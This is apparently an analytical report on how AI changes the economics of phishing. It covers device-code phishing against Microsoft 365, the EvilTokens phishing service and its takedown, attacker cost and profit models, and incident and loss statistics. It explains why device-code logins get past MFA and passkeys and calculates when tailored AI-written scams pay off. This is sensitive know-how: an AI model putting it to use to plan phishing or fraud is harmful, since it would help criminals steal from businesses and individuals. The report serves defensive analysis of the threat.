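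Microsoft (2026) observed a campaign of this kind between 14 and 16 April 2026, and noted that the method gets past any MFA that isn't resistant to phishing. The emails posed as notices about violations of a company's code of conduct. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Warns of Global Phishing Campaign Stealing Authentication Tokens* (2026) reported that the campaign targeted more than 35,000 users in 26 countries, a figure that doesn't show how many tokens were stolen.

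### Logging in on the attacker's behalf

Device-code phishing doesn't need a fake login form. Televisions and printers are awkward to type on, so Microsoft lets people log in on them with a short code. The device displays the code, and the user enters it on Microsoft's website from a computer or phone. Microsoft then gives the device a token.

The attacker starts such a login and sends the clerk the code, telling her she needs it to unlock a document. She goes to the real Microsoft site, enters the code and completes MFA if required. Microsoft then issues the token to the attacker's device. Checking the web address would not have helped her, because she typed her password only into the genuine page.

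Security companies disagree about whether passkeys stop these attacks. Huntress recommended them in May 2026, arguing that they leave the attacker no token to reuse. Brandefense's *Device-Code Phishing* (2026) says the technique defeats even passkeys and hardware keys. The way the login works supports Brandefense. The clerk is at the right address, so her passkey works normally and approves the attacker's device.

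The table assumes that the victim follows the attacker's instructions, and shows whether he then gets in.

| Login method | Page that records what she types | Page that relays the login live | Device-code phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Password and one-time code | Rarely, because the code expires | Yes | Yes |
| Passkey only | No | No | Yes |

A company can block the attack in the last column by turning off device-code logins, which Microsoft recommends wherever possible. This wouldn't affect staff who never log in on a meeting-room screen. An account that has a passkey but still accepts a password as a fallback belongs in one of the first two rows.

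Better text doesn't change any of the entries in this table. It can get more people to the login step, but the account's settings determine whether logging in yields a token.

A high share of MFA-protected accounts among hijacked accounts does not by itself show that MFA is failing. If MFA spreads and works equally well on the new accounts, that share rises even as total takeovers fall. As a hypothetical example, suppose that MFA stops 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and that attackers make 1,000 such attacks. If 90% of accounts have MFA, the attackers take 100 accounts without it and 45 with it, so 31% of the hijacked accounts had MFA. If 99% of accounts have it, they take 10 without it and about 50 with it, so the share rises to 83% while the total falls from 145 to about 60.

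### The rise and fall of EvilTokens

The best-documented case of AI in these later stages is EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals could rent. According to Kleinatland and colleagues, its sellers first posted publicly on the messaging app Telegram on 16 February 2026. Customers got phishing pages, a tool for sending emails, a system for collecting tokens and round-the-clock support.

Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*, reports that EvilTokens cost $1,500 to join and $500 for each renewal. Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, quotes an investigator's figure of $100 to $300 a month. The service sold three products, so the prices may be for different ones.

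Huntress saw the first few compromises on 19 and 24 February. The number jumped on 2 March, and by 19 March the attacks had reached 344 organisations in five countries, including building firms, law firms and charities. Many of the emails invited builders to bid for a contract or asked people to open a document for signing.

No two of the emails that Huntress examined were identical, but three network addresses accounted for about 84% of the logins that followed. Huntress checked that none of its customers had made legitimate use of Railway's addresses in the previous 14 days, then blocked all logins from those addresses across more than 60,000 customer organisations at once. By 23 March the block had stopped 113 attempts.

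As with mail filters, the reused infrastructure made the attacks detectable even though their text was always different. But attackers had already compromised about 350 accounts by then. Railway had also banned the accounts behind one address and three domains after Huntress first contacted it on 6 March, according to CyberScoop's *An AI-powered phishing campaign has compromised hundreds of organizations*, but Huntress was still seeing more than 50 compromises a day two weeks later.

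Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026) describes a second wave of attacks using the same method, which began on 13 April from a different hosting company, BL Networks. The wave produced 113 successful logins in one 48-hour period, but by July it had shrunk to 26 serious incidents in just over three weeks. Huntress didn't firmly attribute it to EvilTokens, so it may have come from other attackers.

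In September 2026 Microsoft used a court order to seize 50 websites and disabled more than 175 other domains. Police in London arrested two men and released them on bail. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, and estimated that about 1,000 criminals had used it, Kapko reports. That is about 12 inboxes per criminal, and little more than one per organisation. The attackers were mostly getting into new organisations, where extra attempts should produce the most additional compromises.

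### How much of this was due to AI

Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* links the 1,380% rise in device-code phishing to attackers' use of AI. The figure compares four months with the previous six, so if it uses totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold. A rise that large is easier to reach from a small number of attacks, and the percentage doesn't show how many there were to begin with. The data also come from only one company's customers.

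Other companies saw a rise too. Push Security found 15 times as many attacks as at the start of the year, according to Okta, which sells login systems. *EvilTokens*, by the security company mnemonic, reports more successful attacks among mnemonic's customers. So the increase is real, but some of it probably replaced other phishing. Okta and another security company, Proofpoint, saw signs that some attackers had switched from pages that relay a login live to device codes. If a victim would have lost a token either way, the switch raises the number of device-code attacks without raising the total number of compromises.

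Totals are even harder to compare than growth rates. *OAuth Device Code Phishing Campaigns Surge with EvilTokens Toolkit* (Vekaria, Archa and colleagues, 2026) reports over 50,000 device-code campaigns between March and early May, or roughly 800 a day. Microsoft counted 10 to 15 a day from mid-March, according to ChannelLife Australia, so the two companies must define "campaign" differently.

The login technique is older than the AI. Huntress's *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* dates the idea to about six years ago. Microsoft (2025) described a group that used it with fake Teams meeting invitations. That attack already got around MFA in the same way.

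Attackers improved their timing in 2026. A device code expires after 15 minutes. Earlier attackers put the code in the email, so it had already expired for anyone who read the email 20 minutes later. The new campaigns requested a code only once the victim had opened the page. Microsoft attributes their higher success rate to this change and to automation. The later request and the automation both raise the access rate *s*, and neither needs a language model to run, although EvilTokens' developers wrote much of their software with AI.

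The evidence that AI wrote the emails is mostly indirect. Kleinatland and colleagues inferred "automation or AI" from the lack of duplicates, and the sellers advertised AI for tailoring emails and getting past filters. Microsoft was more definite, reporting that generative AI had tailored the emails to each victim's role. Nobody has published a comparison between these emails and ordinary templates that led to the same device-code page, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 12,000 inboxes were compromised because the emails were better written. The German experiment suggests that tailoring might account for a 1.5-fold to twofold difference in clicks, far too little to explain a 15-fold rise.

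AI most clearly helped criminals after they had broken into an account. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports Microsoft's estimate that EvilTokens cut the time needed to search a stolen inbox for opportunities from days or weeks to minutes. Its chatbot could summarise and translate the mail, find discussions of bank transfers, pick out the employees who move money and draft a message in a trusted contact's name.

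This matters for the crew that could work through only ten accounts a week. Flare's *What is EvilTokens?* argues that earlier phishing services had already left criminals with more stolen access than they had the skill to exploit. If so, search and drafting limited how many attacks succeeded, and removing that limit could raise the number of thefts even if criminals sent no more phishing emails. Cisco Talos found that ARToken, a control panel for criminals that shares infrastructure with EvilTokens, included tools for reading victims' mail and running payment fraud.

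### Keeping the account

An attacker with a token still has to avoid notice. A quick password change can make a stolen password useless, but Kleinatland and colleagues note that stolen session tokens still work afterward. They also note that one type of token, which the attacker can exchange for fresh access, lasts up to 90 days.

Canceling a user's sessions is the proper remedy, but a token already in use can keep working for up to an hour afterward. Microsoft found that these attackers often used that hour, so it advises companies to disable the account temporarily as well. Some attackers registered their own device within ten minutes of getting in, to keep access for longer. Others waited several hours, then set up mailbox rules that hid or redirected the victim's messages.

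Fluent text is little use against the defences at this stage, which flag logins from unusual places or unfamiliar devices. Huntress told CyberScoop that it had prevented any further activity in all of its customers' cases. If that is right, hundreds of attacks met the definition of a compromise but did the victims little harm beyond the clean-up. Huntress is describing its own product, though, and its customers pay to have their logins monitored, while many small firms have nobody monitoring theirs.

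Attackers also left most compromised accounts alone. Microsoft found that they sorted through the accounts and concentrated on people in financial, executive or administrative roles, looking most closely at those who could approve payments. The inbox of someone who never handles money may be worth little, except as a trusted address for phishing others.

### Why stolen access is hard to turn into money

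In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Florêncio and Herley argued that bank fraud was never limited by a shortage of stolen passwords. American rules required banks to refund consumers whose passwords had been stolen, and a bank that spots a fraudulent transfer can often reverse it. The thief therefore needs a way to turn a reversible transfer into an irreversible one.

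Thieves used money mules to move stolen money. A mule receives the money in his own account and passes it on, often believing he has found a job working from home. He sends it abroad by a method that can't be reversed, so when the bank reverses the original transfer, the mule bears the loss. Florêncio and Herley concluded that thieves were really emptying the mules' accounts.

On this view, the supply of mules limits how many thefts a gang can complete. Suppose a gang has 10,000 bank passwords and 50 mules, and each mule can pass on two transfers before the bank closes his account. The gang can carry out 100 thefts. Doubling the number of passwords would not increase that total, though it might give the gang a better choice of victims.

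Sellers of spam-advertised goods had a similar weak point. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought pills, fake watches and other goods advertised in spam and traced who handled the payments. Three banks processed the payments for over 95% of the advertised goods in the study. A seller could replace a blocked domain in minutes for a few dollars, but finding another bank willing to take such business was slow. The study covered willing buyers, so its figures don't apply to stolen accounts, but intervening at the step that is hardest to replace might work there too.

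False invoices avoid part of the problem that Florêncio and Herley described. When the clerk's colleague pays one, he approves the transfer himself, so the company can't simply tell its bank that a stranger made it with a stolen password. American refund rules also protect consumers, not businesses. This helps explain why EvilTokens searched inboxes for people who move money rather than for bank passwords.

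Better text also helps more at this step than at any other after the click. A colleague has little reason to doubt a request that comes from the clerk's real address, matches her style and concerns an invoice that is actually due. A phone call to the supplier on a number already on file would still expose the request. The attacker also still needs a bank account to receive the money, which better text can't provide.

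Instant payments give banks less time to stop a fraudulent transfer. Slower transfers gave them hours or days, but an instant payment arrives within seconds, and a mule can forward it before anyone complains. Banks still have the few days that Oest and colleagues measured between a victim's visit to a phishing site and the fraud, but they can do much less once the money has been sent.

Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to tell payers, before they authorise a transfer, whether the recipient's name matches the account number. If an invoice carries a real supplier's name and a money mule's account number, the payer should see a warning. The payer can still ignore it, and might do so if the attacker's email is persuasive.

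Cryptocurrency can replace a money mule, because no bank can reverse the transfer. This helps the thief most when the victim pays in cryptocurrency directly. A company that pays invoices from its bank account still sends ordinary money, so the thief needs an account to receive it and an exchange to convert it, and the bank or the exchange may check his identity or freeze the funds.

Cryptocurrency transfers are also public. The sellers of EvilTokens took payment in cryptocurrency, and the exchange Coinbase traced about $1.1 million of their revenue from more than 700 addresses. Nobody could reverse those payments, but Coinbase and Microsoft spent months working out who was behind the service and gave their findings to the police.

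How often EvilTokens' customers managed to steal money is much less clear. Microsoft linked the service to 13 complaints to the FBI, with reported losses of about $1.7 million, or roughly $130,000 each. That is about one complaint for every 900 compromised inboxes. Microsoft considers the total conservative, since many victims never report a fraud and investigators can't link every report to a particular campaign. If there were ten times as many thefts as complaints, about one compromised inbox in 90 would have led to a theft.

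## What a successful compromise costs the attacker

An attacker pays for his failures as well as his successes. The cost per compromise is everything he spends divided by the number of compromises. If each message costs *c*, the messages behind an average compromise cost

**c / (d × p × s)**

With a delivery rate of 5%, a click rate of 4% and an access rate of 10%, one message in 5,000 leads to a compromise. At four cents each, 5,000 messages cost $200, and the attacker still has to pay for the login page, the search of the account and the cash-out. Replacing the access rate *s* with the conversion rate *q*, the share of clicks that earn the attacker money, gives the cost per paying victim.

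### A model of the attacker's profit

Heiding and colleagues calculated the expected profit from one phishing email as

**profit = m × p × q − w × t − C**

Here *m* is the money from a successful attack, *w* is the hourly wage the phisher could earn elsewhere, *t* is the number of hours he spends on the email, and *C* is his other costs for it.

For emails that the AI researched and wrote on its own, the researchers used the 53.8% click rate from their experiment and allowed one minute of labour. They priced that labour at either the American average wage of $34.55 an hour or a global average of $2.25. The other costs came to five cents per email, with four cents for the AI and one for the domain, since they assumed that filters flag a new domain after about 100 emails and that a replacement costs about $1. They set the payoff at $136 and tried conversion rates of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%.

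At the middle conversion rate, each AI-written email brings in $1.72 on average. At the lower wage it costs just under nine cents, which leaves a profit of $1.63. The table shows the profit per hour after subtracting the lower wage.

| Email | q = 0.6% | q = 2.35% | q = 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | −$1.90 | −$0.80 | $2.70 |
| Human experts | −$1.40 | $1.20 | $9.40 |
| AI alone | $21.10 | $98.00 | $341.90 |
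| AI with human help | $7.70 | $39.70 | $141.10 |

At the American wage, an attacker using the AI's emails loses $11 an hour at the lowest conversion rate, but makes $66 at the middle rate and $310 at the highest.

These figures exclude the cost of building the AI tool, which the researchers estimate at $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour. At the lower wage, the phisher recovers that cost after targeting 2,832 people if the conversion rate is 7.9%, 9,878 people if it is 2.35%, and 45,860 if it is 0.6%.

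The gap between AI and manual phishing depends heavily on how labour is counted in the model. It includes 15 minutes of work for every copy of the spam email, although a phisher can write the email once and send it to everyone. If he sent it to 1,000 people, the work would take less than a second per person, and at the middle conversion rate he would make 36 cents per email instead of losing 20 cents. The AI's email would still make about 4.6 times as much, almost entirely because more people clicked on it.

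The model also counts 30 minutes for each copy of the experts' email, although they wrote one text for all 24 recipients. Dividing the half-hour among the 24 raises the experts' profit from $1.20 an hour to about $80, not far below the AI's $98. Heiding and colleagues argue that a shared email works only when the recipients have a lot in common, as their volunteers did. When they researched and wrote four tailored emails by hand, each took about 34 minutes, so half an hour is reasonable for manual spear phishing. But they didn't test how many people would click on such emails.

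### How reliable the inputs are

The conversion rates come from lawful online marketing. The lowest is for real estate, the highest for food and drink, and the median across industries is 2.35%. Heiding and colleagues chose them because they found no credible estimates for phishing. They note that the true rate could be higher if people who fall for the email are easier to fool afterwards, or lower if some realise their mistake after clicking.

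Oest and colleagues measured a fraud rate of at least 7.42% among visitors to phishing pages, which is close to the model's highest rate. But those pages targeted customers of a financial firm, whose logins give direct access to money, and the firm may have reversed some of the fraudulent transactions. A stolen university login would probably lead to money less often.

The $136 payoff is an average across very different crimes, taken from a web page of industry statistics. Heiding and colleagues consider it conservative and suggest payoffs could range from $10 for a stolen login to more than $10,000 for a targeted fraud against a company. They also assume that people with more money to steal are as easy to fool as everyone else.

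The model leaves out all work after the click, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably makes phishing look too profitable. At the middle conversion rate, the average click brings in $3.20. After paying for the emails, a phisher who could earn the lower wage in an ordinary job could spend about 80 minutes following up each click before that job became the better option, compared with only three and a half minutes for one who could earn the American wage.

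Many people who click leave without typing anything, so the attacker has nothing to follow up. If one click in ten gives him access, he can spend about 13 hours on each account at the lower wage, or 35 minutes at the American wage. Searching a mailbox and preparing a convincing fraud by hand could easily take longer than 35 minutes.

### What happens when filters stop some of the emails

The model has no delivery rate, so it treats every email as reaching an inbox. Multiplying the revenue by *d* corrects this. At the lower wage, an AI-written email costs $0.0875, so the phisher breaks even when

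**d = 0.0875 / (136 × p × q)**

The table shows the delivery rate the attacker needs if the click rate is the same as in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, and if it is 10%, roughly the rate for AI-written spear phishing at the German university.

| Click rate | q = 0.6% | q = 2.35% | q = 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.8% | 20% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | Loses money even at 100% | 27% | 8% |

At the middle conversion rate, the lower click rate raises the delivery rate the attacker needs to break even from about 5% to about 27%. A mail provider that cut delivery from 50% to 25% would therefore turn a small profit into a small loss at the lower click rate. If the tool needed no human labour, the two break-even delivery rates would fall to about 3% and 16%.

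A phisher needs many more targets to recover the tool's $16,120 cost when few of his emails reach an inbox. With a 53.8% click rate and the middle conversion rate, he needs 9,878 targets if every email arrives and about 191,000 if only 10% do.

AI still makes a large difference to spear phishing. Tailoring an email by hand takes 34 minutes and costs about $1.29, including the domain, even at the lower wage. If those emails drew as many clicks as AI-written ones, the phisher would need a delivery rate of about 75% to break even. AI would therefore make spear phishing profitable at delivery rates between 5% and 75%, where tailoring by hand would lose money.

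A larger payoff lowers the thresholds in proportion. If a successful attack brought in $1,360 instead of $136, the phisher would break even at a delivery rate of 0.5% with the higher click rate and 2.7% with the lower one. Filters that make mass consumer fraud unprofitable may therefore not deter an attacker who targets people who can approve large payments.

### When tailoring is worth the extra cost

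Czybik and colleagues generated 4,010 tailored emails for about $120, or about three cents each. Web searches cost $20, and renting a graphics processor cost roughly $100. A generic text costs almost nothing per recipient, so tailoring benefits an attacker only if the extra clicks are worth more than about three cents per email sent.

Suppose that a generic email costs one cent to send and a tailored one costs four cents, that every email reaches an inbox, and that 2.35% of clicks lead to payment. If 3.9% of recipients click on the generic email, the attacker spends about $11 per paying victim. If 10% click on the tailored one, the attacker spends about $17, because it draws only 2.6 times as many clicks for four times the cost. With $1,000 and unlimited addresses, an attacker would get about 92 paying victims from generic emails and 59 from tailored ones.

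Tailoring is the cheaper way to find a victim only when sending costs more than about two cents per delivered message. The threshold rises to about six cents if the generic email has a click rate of 6.8%, as the AI's generic email did among people with public information. These thresholds don't depend on the conversion rate, as long as it is the same for both kinds of email.

They also don't change if filters stop equal shares of generic and tailored emails, because the attacker pays to write and send the blocked emails too. But filters may stop more of the generic emails, for example by recognising identical copies. If sending costs one cent per email, tailored emails would cost less per victim when their delivery rate is at least 1.6 times that of generic ones.

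Using trusted accounts can make sending much more expensive. Suppose a hijacked account costs the attacker $50 and can send 500 messages before the provider shuts it down. Each message then costs ten cents, and the attacker spends about $109 per paying victim with generic emails and $55 with tailored ones.

Addresses can be scarce too, for example when the attacker is targeting one company. The table shows what he would earn from a list of 5,000 people, again assuming that every email is delivered, sending costs one cent and the payoff is $136. The last row uses the 24.2% click rate of the emails written by hand at the German university. Each of those took seven minutes to write, and that time is counted at $2.25 an hour.

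| Email | Cost per message | Click rate | Cost per paying victim | Paying victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1 cent | 3.9% | $11 | 5 | $570 |
| Tailored by AI | 4 cents | 10% | $17 | 12 | $1,400 |
| Tailored by hand | 27 cents | 24.2% | $48 | 28 | $2,500 |

The generic email is the cheapest way to find a victim, but it misses most of the money that could be stolen from the people on the list. Writing each email by hand earns the most if the writer is paid $2.25 an hour, but a phishing expert is unlikely to work for that wage, and 5,000 emails would take one person 583 hours. At American wages, each handwritten email would cost about $4 and bring in 77 cents on average.

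Cheap tailored text is most useful to attackers who have few addresses to target or few trusted accounts to send from. An attacker who can reach unlimited inboxes for a cent each does better by sending everyone the same generic email.

### The narrow margins of spam

Even extremely cheap messages can cost more than they bring in. The researchers who infiltrated the Storm network in 2008 also tracked its advertisements for an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of these emails with links the researchers had changed, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Their orders would have brought in $2,731.88.

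Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails at the time. At that price, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000, or about $900 for each order of roughly $100. Storm's operators kept sending the advertisements anyway. The researchers suggested that the operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, on computers they had already hijacked, and so avoided the retail price. The pharmacy emails and the emails that spread Storm's own software went to almost the same mix of domains, which supports this explanation.

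The researchers estimated that they had seen only about 1.5% of Storm's activity. They scaled up the sales they observed and estimated that the pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day, and would bring in $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously, though the operators probably shared this with the pharmacy. The estimate is based on 28 sales, and the researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

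At $80 per million, each spam email cost 0.008 cents. Heiding and colleagues allow five cents for an AI-written email and its domain, 625 times as much. AI has made tailored messages cheap compared with human labour, but at five cents each, Storm's 350 million emails would have cost $17.5 million.

### Why a scammer may not want more replies

Some scams take much more work to finish than to start. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger emails an offer of a share in a fortune, then tries to persuade anyone who replies to send money. Sending the offer takes almost no effort, but each reply leads to a long exchange of emails and sometimes phone calls.

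Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that scammers use such a notorious story because it puts off people who would reply at first but never pay. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries.

Herley called a target "viable" if attacking that person would bring a net profit. A false positive is someone who takes up the scammer's time and pays nothing. Let *v* be the density of viable victims, meaning their share of the people attacked. If a success brings a net gain of *G* and a failure costs *C*, attacking everyone is profitable only when

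**v > C / (G + C)**

For example, if 1% of people are viable, the gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

The table compares two scam emails using invented numbers. Each paying victim sends $2,000, and the scammer has to hold a conversation with everyone who replies.

| Email | Replies | People who would pay | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at $0.50 per conversation |
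|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible story | 10,000 | 20 | −$160,000 | $35,000 |
| Absurd story | 200 | 10 | $16,000 | $19,900 |

At $20 per conversation, a scammer who uses the plausible story finds twice as many victims but loses money on the other 9,980 people. Sending ten times as many copies would multiply the loss by ten. Cheaper first contact does not help him, because he already has more replies than he can afford to answer.

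Attackers can also try to pick out viable people before contacting them. Herley modelled an attacker who scores everyone and attacks those above a threshold. In one example, the score ranks a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time, and a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. If 10% of people are viable, the most profitable threshold selects 82% of them, or 8.2% of the population. If only 1% are viable, it selects 34% of them, or 0.34% of the population. Making viable people ten times rarer cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24, because the attacker also has to raise the threshold to avoid wasting effort on non-viable people.

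Better scoring can have a much larger effect. Suppose one person in 100,000 is viable and a success brings in 100 times what a failure costs. By Herley's figures, an attacker whose score ranks people correctly 90% of the time would attack only 0.19% of the viable people. At 99%, he would attack 32% of them. If using AI to research targets improved attackers' scores this much, the number of victims could increase greatly. But Herley doubted that attackers could reach such accuracy when victims are rare, because they would need many past victims to learn from.

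Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* criticises Herley for having no data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian story may come mostly from inexperienced scammers who copy an old format and rarely earn anything, while a few scammers make more with better stories. If so, the absurd story isn't a clever way to filter out people who won't pay. Even then, a scammer who spends hours on each reply would still lose that time whenever the person doesn't pay.

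### If a chatbot holds the conversation

Schneier and Raghavan accepted Herley's explanation in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023), but argued that chatbots would change the result. They thought scammers already got enough replies but lacked the time to persuade the people who replied. A chatbot could do that for them, so one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams at once, in any language.

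They also expected scammers to tell better stories, because a subtle and flexible scammer can fool many more people than an absurd email. In the invented example, once a conversation costs less than about $2, the plausible story becomes more profitable than the absurd one, and the number of paying victims doubles from 10 to 20. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar warns that people who feel safe because they would never fall for the Nigerian prince scam may face more sophisticated ones.

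This is a stronger reason than cheaper emails to expect AI to raise the number of victims. The scammer can send as many first messages as before and still find more people who pay, because he can answer everyone who replies. Researchers quoted in Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) expect chatbots to build the victim's trust, with a person taking over only for the final stage.

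Cheap conversations would also weaken one of Herley's proposed defences. He suggested flooding scammers with plausible targets who would never pay, because even a moderate drop in the density of viable victims can make an attack unprofitable. Some volunteers already waste scammers' time this way, but they would do little harm if each fake target took up a few cents of computing instead of $20 of the scammer's labour.

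Lower costs also help attackers survive bad luck. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on average, an attacker has a 37% chance of no success in the first 1,000 attempts. Herley pointed out that at $20 per attempt, the attacker would then have lost $20,000 without knowing whether he was unlucky or had misjudged the opportunity. At nine cents per attempt, he would have lost about $90 and could easily continue.

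In account phishing, AI reduces the work of examining each stolen mailbox. Cisco Talos reports that EvilTokens' AI models scored each mailbox's financial exposure and produced three tailored fraud scenarios for it, which helps criminals choose the accounts worth their time.

### What criminals pay for tools and access

Criminals can avoid the $16,120 cost of building a tool by renting one, although most rented kits provide fake login pages and don't research each target. Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service designed to defeat MFA, appeared in August 2023, and Cloudflare helped disrupt it in March 2026. Cloudflare says its price started at about $120, and the security company SOCRadar lists it at $120 for ten days and up to $350 a month. SOCRadar lists a competitor, EvilProxy, at $150 to $600 a month, depending partly on which login service the customer wants to attack.

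EvilTokens was more expensive, with a $1,500 joining fee and a charge of $500 for the first month. If both were due together, a new customer paid $2,000, which would buy 50,000 AI-written emails at four cents each. A separate tool, Portal Browser, cost another $500 for permanent use, according to Cisco Talos.

Coinbase traced $1.1 million in payments to the sellers of EvilTokens, and Microsoft linked EvilTokens to 12,000 compromised inboxes, which works out to roughly $90 in fees per inbox. The true figure would be higher if Coinbase missed some payments and lower if Microsoft missed some inboxes. This estimate covers only part of the cost of a compromise, because it leaves out the customers' labour and any other tools they bought.

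At four cents per email, criminals would have had to send about 2,300 emails per compromised inbox for the emails to cost as much as the fees. Nobody has published how many they sent. If they needed only a few hundred, making the emails free would have cut the total cost per compromise by at most about a tenth.

Older prices suggest that stolen access used to be worth very little. Herley cited reports that criminals sold stolen credentials for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, and he attributed the low price to the difficulty of turning access into money. Malware-infected computers in developed countries sold for about $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each.

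Such prices also show how expensive it could be to get access by phishing. Storm's electronic-postcard campaign sent about 265,000 emails for each person who ran the program. At the $80 per million that spammers charged, each infected computer would have cost about $21, more than 100 times what Herley's figures suggest it would have sold for. The prices come from different years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that criminals who sold infected computers had much cheaper ways to infect them than hiring a spammer.

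EvilTokens' customers paid far more per account than those old prices. They were buying access to company email, where one false invoice can bring in more than an ordinary person's bank account. But their spending doesn't show the average customer made a profit.

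## What incident and loss figures show as volume has grown

If more attempts lead to more successful attacks, breaches and losses should have risen along with attempts since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Total reported losses have risen steeply, but phishing's share of breaches has not, and the organisations that count attempts disagree about whether attempts have risen much.

### Attempts, breaches and losses since 2022

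The longest-running count of attempts comes from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports from its members and the public. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (APWG, 2026) explains that the count covers phishing websites, not emails, and gives the totals for 2024 and 2025.

Three sources cover breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, and counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers intrusions investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), DSIT, the British government's technology department, asked a representative sample of organisations what they had noticed over the past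 12 months.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) totals the losses victims report to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) totals the payment fraud losses reported by British banks and card companies, and Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* cites an earlier total.

| Measure | Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
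|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | APWG | – | – | 3.76m | 3.8m | 2.04m |
| Share of breaches involving phishing | Verizon | – | – | 16% | 16% | – |
| Share of intrusions that began with email phishing | Mandiant | 22% | 17% | 14% | 6% | – |
| British businesses reporting a breach or attack | DSIT | – | 50% | 43% | 43% | – |
| British businesses reporting a cyber crime | DSIT | – | 22% | 20% | 19% | – |
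| All losses reported to the FBI | FBI | $10.3bn | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | $20.9bn | – |
| British payment fraud losses | UK Finance | – | £1.17bn | £1.23bn | £1.28bn | – |

Dashes mark gaps in the series. The British loss figure for 2024 is worked back from the 4% rise that UK Finance reported for 2025. Verizon's and DSIT's reporting years don't match calendar years, so the table puts each edition in the year that supplied most of its data. Verizon's latest edition, for example, covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

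Losses reported to the FBI doubled in three years. But APWG's count of attempts hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the table can't show what happens to compromises when attempts multiply.

### Whether attempts have risen

APWG's quarterly counts of phishing sites total 3.88 million for 2025, about 3% more than in 2024. In the first half of 2026, it counted 4% fewer than in the first half of 2025. The June 2026 count of 425,808 was the highest for any month in more than three years, but below the 597,789 counted in April 2023. The second quarter of 2023 had 1.28 million, more than any quarter since (APWG, 2025).

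Other counts rose much faster. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* recorded 1.96 million phishing attacks in the year to April 2025 and 4.25 million in the following year. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, wrote in a foreword to UK Finance's report that phishing attempts at nine British financial institutions rose 140% in 2025. Huntress's 1,380% rise covered only device-code phishing. Each organisation draws on different reports or customers, so the apparent trend depends heavily on the source.

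APWG's method could also miss AI's most direct effect, because it counts 10,000 different emails written by a language model as one attack if they all lead to the same fake login page. APWG also counts email campaigns by their subject lines, which a model can easily vary. That count fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. Reporting may account for some of these swings, because APWG says mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it.

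None of these counts is *N*, the number of messages sent.

### Breaches that start with an email

The share of Mandiant's investigations that began with email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, counting only cases where it could identify how the attacker got in. If the total number of intrusions had stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, the number caused by email phishing would have fallen by 57%. Total intrusions would have had to grow 2.3-fold over that period to keep the number caused by email phishing steady.

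Part of the latest fall may come from a change in categories, because Mandiant now distinguishes more carefully between email and voice phishing. Voice phishing caused 11% of intrusions in 2025. Together, the two caused 17%, more than the 14% for email alone the year before. Mandiant defines voice phishing as having a live person steer the conversation, so it takes far more labour per target than email phishing.

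Mandiant's cases also tend to be serious intrusions. A small builder who has one mailbox compromised and pays one false invoice is unlikely to hire Mandiant, so these figures could include almost none of the 12,000 inboxes that Microsoft linked to EvilTokens.

Phishing's share of breaches in Verizon's data stayed at 16%, while Verizon examined more than 22,000 breaches for its latest edition, more than for any previous one. A constant share of a larger total would mean more phishing breaches. But the total depends on which organisations contribute cases and how many they send, so it doesn't measure the breach rate across the economy.

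DSIT's survey comes closer to a rate because it covers a sample of all businesses. However, its headline figure mixes attempts with successes, since an organisation that only noticed a phishing email can count as having had a "breach or attack". The survey also counts a business once whether it noticed one such email or 10,000. The figure can therefore stay flat at 43% even if phishing has become easier and more frequent, as staff interviewed by the researchers thought it had.

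The fall from 50% to 43% is also hard to interpret. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) attributed it mainly to fewer very small and small businesses identifying phishing attacks. Filters may have stopped more of the emails, or, as with Gmail's user reports, better writing may have made them harder to recognise, so fewer were counted.

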